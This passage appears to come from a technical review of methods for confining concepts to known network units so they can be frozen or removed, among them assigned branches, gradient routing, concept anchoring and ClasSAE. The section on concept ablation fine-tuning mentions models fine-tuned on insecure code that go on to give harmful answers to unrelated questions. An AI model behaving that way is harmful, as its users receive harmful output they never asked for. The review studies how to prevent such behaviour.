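The simplest addition to the training objective is a reward for class selectivity. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos tried this in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* by adding the units' average selectivity, multiplied by a constant. The constant's sign determined whether training encouraged or discouraged selective units.

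Encouraging selectivity lowered test accuracy in every network and dataset tested, while discouraging it did much less harm. A ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, gained more than two points of accuracy when selectivity was discouraged, and a CIFAR-10 network lost only about two points when its selectivity fell almost to zero.

In *On the Special Role of Class-Selective Neurons in Early Training* (2023), Ranadive and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Class-selective neurons appeared during the first few passes through the data, and most then lost their selectivity. The network depended on these neurons at that stage. Discouraging selectivity from the start lowered the network's final accuracy, while discouraging it later made little difference. The selective units in a finished network may therefore be left over from early training, which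 would help explain why selectivity is a poor guide to which units to freeze.

These findings are a reason against making every unit selective, but freezing doesn't require that. It can remove one class if a known group of units holds the network's information about that class.

### Branches with assigned classes

Avranas and Kountouris, in *Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt* (2022), assigned classes to groups of units before training. They started from ResNeXt, an image classifier made of blocks with parallel branches. Each block sends its input x through N branches and adds their outputs to x:

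y = x + Σₙ Tₙ(x)

In the last stage of their CIFAR-10 network, each class uses three of the ten branches. For example, airplanes use branches 1, 4 and 7, and dogs use 3, 5 and 8. The assignment spreads the classes evenly over the branches and keeps their sets of branches as different as possible, so no two classes share more than one branch. It does not depend on what the classes look like.

During training, the method measures each branch's energy, which is the average of its squared outputs, and rescales the branches so that their energies add up to N. It then adds a penalty for energy in the wrong branches:

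(1/N) Σₙ (rEₙ − wₙ)⁴

Here Eₙ is the energy of branch n, wₙ is 1 if the image's class uses that branch and 0 if it doesn't, and r is the share of branches each class uses. With three branches out of ten, r is 0.3. The penalty is zero when each of the three assigned branches has an energy of 10/3 and the other seven have zero energy.

This raised accuracy instead of lowering it:

| Dataset | Ordinary ResNeXt | With assigned branches |
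|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| ImageNet | 79.5% | 80.2% |

The constraint here is looser than Leavitt and Morcos's, which may explain why the gain seems to contradict their results. All classes share the branches in the first blocks, and each later branch serves several classes. Tightening the constraint lowered accuracy. Replacing the fourth power in the penalty with a square reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 93.1%, and using the absolute value reduced it to 87.1%. On CIFAR-100, specialising the early blocks as well lowered accuracy by about a percentage point. Avranas and Kountouris also switched off random branches during training, as in dropout, which may account for part of the gain.

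The assigned branches let researchers extract a detector for a single class from the network. To get an airplane detector, Avranas and Kountouris kept only the airplane branches in every block and the airplane logit. The detector needed no further training apart from choosing a threshold for the logit. The detectors had 27% to 38% of the original parameters, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, 93% of the images they accepted belonged to the right class, and they found 77% of the images of that class. When the researchers cut up an ordinary ResNeXt in the same way, only 13% of the accepted images belonged to the right class.

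But extracting a class is easier than removing it. Suppose we freeze the airplane branches, 1, 4 and 7, at zero in the last stage. Branch 1 also serves birds and trucks, branch 4 serves deer and ships, and branch 7 serves automobiles and cats. Six of the other nine classes would lose one of their three branches, and only dogs, frogs and horses would keep all of theirs. Removing a class more cleanly would require branches that each serve only one class, and with a thousand classes that would take at least a thousand branches per block.

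Avranas and Kountouris didn't test such a freeze. In their removal experiment, they used each image's true class to choose which branches to remove. Removing branches assigned to that class lowered accuracy, and removing the others tended to raise it slightly. Removing every assigned branch from one block didn't always make accuracy collapse, because the input x bypasses the branches and carries information to the next block.

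In a variant of the design, the blocks placed the branch outputs side by side instead of adding them, and fewer than 20% of the images that the extracted detectors accepted were correct. This arrangement leaks information because the next block receives information about which branches are inactive, which helps to identify the class. The network that picks the larger of two numbers had the same problem, because a zero carried information there.

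### Controlling which examples train which units

Training changes each weight according to a gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these gradients, depending on the training example. In the simplest version, a layer with activations a passes on

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

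where m is a list of ones and zeros, and stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient back through. The sum always equals a, so the whole network still takes part in every answer. But the example changes the earlier weights only through the units where m is 1.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder for MNIST digits, a network that compresses each image into 32 numbers and then redraws the image from them. They used images of digits 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers, and images of digits 5 to 9 to train only the last 16. A penalty on the size of all 32 numbers discouraged the network from using more than it needed.

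To check the split, they trained a new decoder to redraw every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. Its average error was 0.08 to 0.09 on digits 5 to 9 and 0.31 to 0.33 on digits 0 to 4, which it drew as nearly the same blur every time. In another version, they divided the numbers into ten parts, one for each digit. Freezing the part for 6 should then stop the autoencoder from drawing sixes, but they only tested where the information was and didn't try the freeze.

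Routing alone was not enough to separate the digits. Without the size penalty, even an autoencoder trained on only half of the digits produced encodings from which a decoder could redraw the other half. Handwritten digits are made of similar strokes, so a network that can describe a 5 can largely describe a 3. Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" and say that the cleanest results depended on particular settings.

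### Routing a subject in a language model

For language models, they used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers before training.
2. Train the model on everything, but at chosen words in texts on the unwanted subject, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero. Most of the learning from these words then goes into the extra neurons.
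3. Delete the extra neurons, and briefly fine-tune the model on acceptable text to repair the damage.

Deleting the neurons is equivalent to freezing them at zero. The first test used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories were the ones that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the total.

An alternative is to leave the unwanted stories out of the training data. When every such story was labelled, this filtering held up best against retraining on 64 forest stories to restore the ability. When some of the labels were missing, Expand, Route, Ablate removed more of the ability than filtering did, and the removal also held up better against retraining. However, it raised the error on the other stories, and the increase was larger when Cloud and colleagues routed more text.

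The likely reason is called absorption. Labelled forest stories create useful features in the extra neurons. When an unlabelled forest story comes up, these neurons are already active and help predict it, so the original neurons have less to learn. A rival method that sends each story through only one of two separate modules didn't show this effect, because unlabelled forest stories never reached the forest module.

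Absorption can also capture more than intended. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the single word "California" to one number in the residual stream. After training, that number was also closely linked to the output weights for Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento. This is useful if the labels cover only part of a subject, but it is an unwanted side effect for someone who wants to block California and keep Oregon.

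The largest test used a 0.7-billion-parameter model and hazardous biology. Cloud and colleagues chose 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. These are the increases in loss compared with the model before the neurons were switched off:

| | Hazardous biology text | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| After switching off the neurons | +1.69 | +1.94 |
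| After fine-tuning on general text, then retraining on two biology documents | +0.18 | +0.03 |

Switching off the neurons harmed the model's predictions on general text even more than on biology text. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the probability the model gave the true next token fell to about 19% of its earlier value on biology text and 14% on general text. The rest of the network had come to rely on those neurons for both kinds of text.

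The difference appeared only after 32 steps of fine-tuning on general text. The model recovered nearly all of its general ability but not all of its ability in biology, even after the attempt to restore it. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the measurement hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than those words. An increase of 0.18 is still modest, since the true next token keeps 83% of its earlier probability.

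An operator who wants to freeze the neurons for one user and release them for the next would probably have to keep two versions of the model, because the repaired weights suit a model without those neurons. Training with the neurons sometimes switched off might avoid this problem, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Fixing red to a known direction

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) control activations directly in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. The later summary *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* distinguishes anchoring, which adds terms to the training objective that pull activations to a chosen place, from gradient routing, which restricts which weights an example can change. The work appeared at a workshop of the 2026 ICLR conference.

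Their network is an autoencoder for colours. It takes the amounts of red, green and blue, turns them into four or five hidden activations, rescales these to length one, and rebuilds the colour. Besides the ordinary error, the training objective has two extra terms. One pushes apart the activations of different colours when they point in almost the same direction. The other, the anchor, applies only to colours with the label "red":

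1 − ẑ·v

Here ẑ is the list of rescaled activations, and v is the direction reserved for red, which is the first hidden unit. The anchor term is zero when a labelled colour activates only that unit.

Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09%) had the label. The labels were also unreliable, as even pure red received one only 8% of the time. But the examples were drawn repeatedly from just 512 colours, so each colour came up nearly 190 times on average. This small share of labels therefore covered the reddish colours much more thoroughly than it would cover a subject in a large collection of text.

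To suppress red, Fraser and Wielopolski subtract the component of the activations along v. Pure red then comes out as dark grey, with a mean squared error of 0.28. They had expected about 0.25, the error for replacing red with medium grey. They call this a theoretical bound, but the measured error exceeds it, so 0.25 is better read as an estimate.

Suppressing red also increases the error for similar colours. The error grows with the square of a colour's similarity to red, which is scored from 0 to 1 by comparing hue, saturation and brightness. A colour with a similarity of 0.5 should therefore have about a quarter of the error of pure red. This is because the subtraction moves a colour's activations in proportion to how far they extend along v. If they extend half as far as red's, and the output also moves half as far, the squared error is a quarter as large.

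This rule accounted for 99% of the variation in error between colours in the best of 60 trained networks, and for 95% on average. The rule makes the damage predictable, but it also means that suppressing red in this network always affects orange.

### Keeping other colours off the same axis

Fraser and Wielopolski also tried removing red permanently, by setting all the weights into and out of the first hidden unit to zero. This is the same as freezing the unit at zero before the rescaling step. These are the increases in error in the networks they selected:

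| Colour | Suppression | Zeroed weights | Zeroed weights, with the axis reserved for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Zeroing the weights destroyed cyan as well as red. The anchor had pulled red to one end of the axis, but nothing prevented the network from putting cyan, the opposite colour, at the other end.

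A strict freeze at zero after the rescaling should have changed cyan too. Suppression probably left cyan unchanged because, according to the appendix, the strength of the suppression depends only on the positive part of the reading along v, so colours at the negative end stay as they are. If so, suppression was a one-sided clamp, and a true freeze would have been less selective than the table suggests.

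To reserve the axis, they trained new networks with five hidden units and two more terms. These terms pushed all colours, labelled or not, off the red axis and away from its negative end. They were strong early in training and then faded, and the anchor then pulled red into the empty space. Zeroing the weights after this training removed red and left cyan intact.

After this removal, red no longer came out grey. Without its main activation, pure red has only small activations left, and rescaling them to length one turns them into a nearly arbitrary direction. A random colour would have an expected error of one third, close to the 0.34 that Fraser and Wielopolski measured. The error for other colours followed the cube of their similarity to red, so a colour with a similarity of 0.5 should have about an eighth of red's error. They suspect that the rescaling causes this cubic relationship but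 have not derived it.

The reserved axis made training less reliable. The cube rule explained 98% of the variation in the best network, but the average across all 60 networks was 86%, and results varied widely. The researchers also had to change the strength of each extra term during training on a hand-tuned schedule, and they found no fixed settings that worked. According to the later summary, anchoring needed longer training than such a simple network normally takes.

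Some concepts need more than one direction. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to two hidden units, where the hues formed a circle. Zeroing both units spoiled every vivid colour but left black, grey and white unchanged. A digit or a subject might likewise need several units, and someone would have to guess how many before training.

### Training the autoencoder instead of the network

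If the network is already trained, an SAE can still be trained with the classes in mind, as Stępień and colleagues do in ClasSAE. Alongside the SAE, they train a table that assigns some of the classes to each feature. They limit these assignments to an average of 40 of the 1,000 classes per feature.

The training objective rewards a high share of the features an image activates having claimed the image's class. If an image of a church activates 380 features and 285 of them have claimed "church", the score for "church" is 0.75. Training can raise this score by changing the claims or by changing which features the image activates, so the features themselves become more closely tied to classes.

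The main version of ClasSAE reproduced 93.4% of the variation in how CLIP, an image-recognition model, represents ImageNet photographs, compared with 97.3% for an ordinary SAE of the same type. With randomly shuffled labels, the figure was 97.7%, so the loss comes from aligning features with real classes. Training ClasSAE also took about an hour instead of less than ten minutes.

In return, edits aimed at one class did less damage to the others when they covered enough features. One benchmark gives a high score when an edit disrupts a simple detector for the target class but not the detectors for other classes. With 20 features edited, ClasSAE scored 0.08 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.45. With 600 features, ClasSAE scored 0.51 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.05. ClasSAE spreads each class over more features, but fewer of those features seem to matter to other classes.

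A second test weakened features in proportion to how strongly they indicated the unwanted class, and used a single classifier for all classes. Accuracy on the classes to be kept fell by 2.3 points with ClasSAE and 7.5 with the ordinary SAE. Stępień and colleagues don't report how much accuracy on the removed class fell, only how much more it fell than with a scrambled version of the same edit.

The extra reconstruction error could weaken a freeze in practice, because an operator who adds the error back also restores any trace of the unwanted class that the error contains.

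### Freezing only while the network learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning ablates concepts in a model's activations during fine-tuning, instead of after training as is usual. Casademunt and colleagues introduced it in 2025 for language models that learn more from fine-tuning than their developers intended. For instance, models fine-tuned to write insecure code may start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

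The researchers look for directions in the model that represent the unwanted concept, using tools such as SAEs. During fine-tuning, they remove these directions from the activations on every pass, so the model has to learn to fit the training data without them. They stop removing the directions once fine-tuning ends. In the insecure-code case, this made harmful answers about ten times rarer without making the model worse at the task it was trained on.

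This method shapes what a model learns from new data but doesn't remove what it has already learned. It also requires someone to find the right directions, a step that anchoring and gradient routing try to avoid.

### What someone has to know before training

| Method | Largest network in these experiments | What someone must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned branches | ImageNet classifier with 25 million parameters | All the classes, with a label for every training image |
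| Gradient routing | Language model with 0.7 billion parameters | Which words or examples belong to the unwanted subject, and which units should learn from them |
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | Colour autoencoder with five hidden units | The concept, some labelled examples, and how many directions it needs |
| ClasSAE | SAE with 16,384 features, on a finished image model | All the classes, with a label for every image used to train the SAE |
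| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Language model with 32 billion parameters | The directions that represent the unwanted concept |

Only assigned branches, gradient routing and anchoring control where the network itself stores something. Of these, only gradient routing has results for a language model of any size. Nobody has yet shown that anchoring works in a transformer, where information about a concept could bypass the anchored layer through the residual stream, or attention could copy it from earlier words.

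The number of concepts is another limit. Cloud and colleagues suspect that giving many concepts their own regions would noticeably raise a model's error, and Fraser and Wielopolski expect that many anchors would compete with one another during training. An operator could probably reserve places for a few subjects that are certain to need blocking, such as hazardous biology. If a new subject needs blocking after release, the operator has to train the network again or search the finished network for where that subject is represented.
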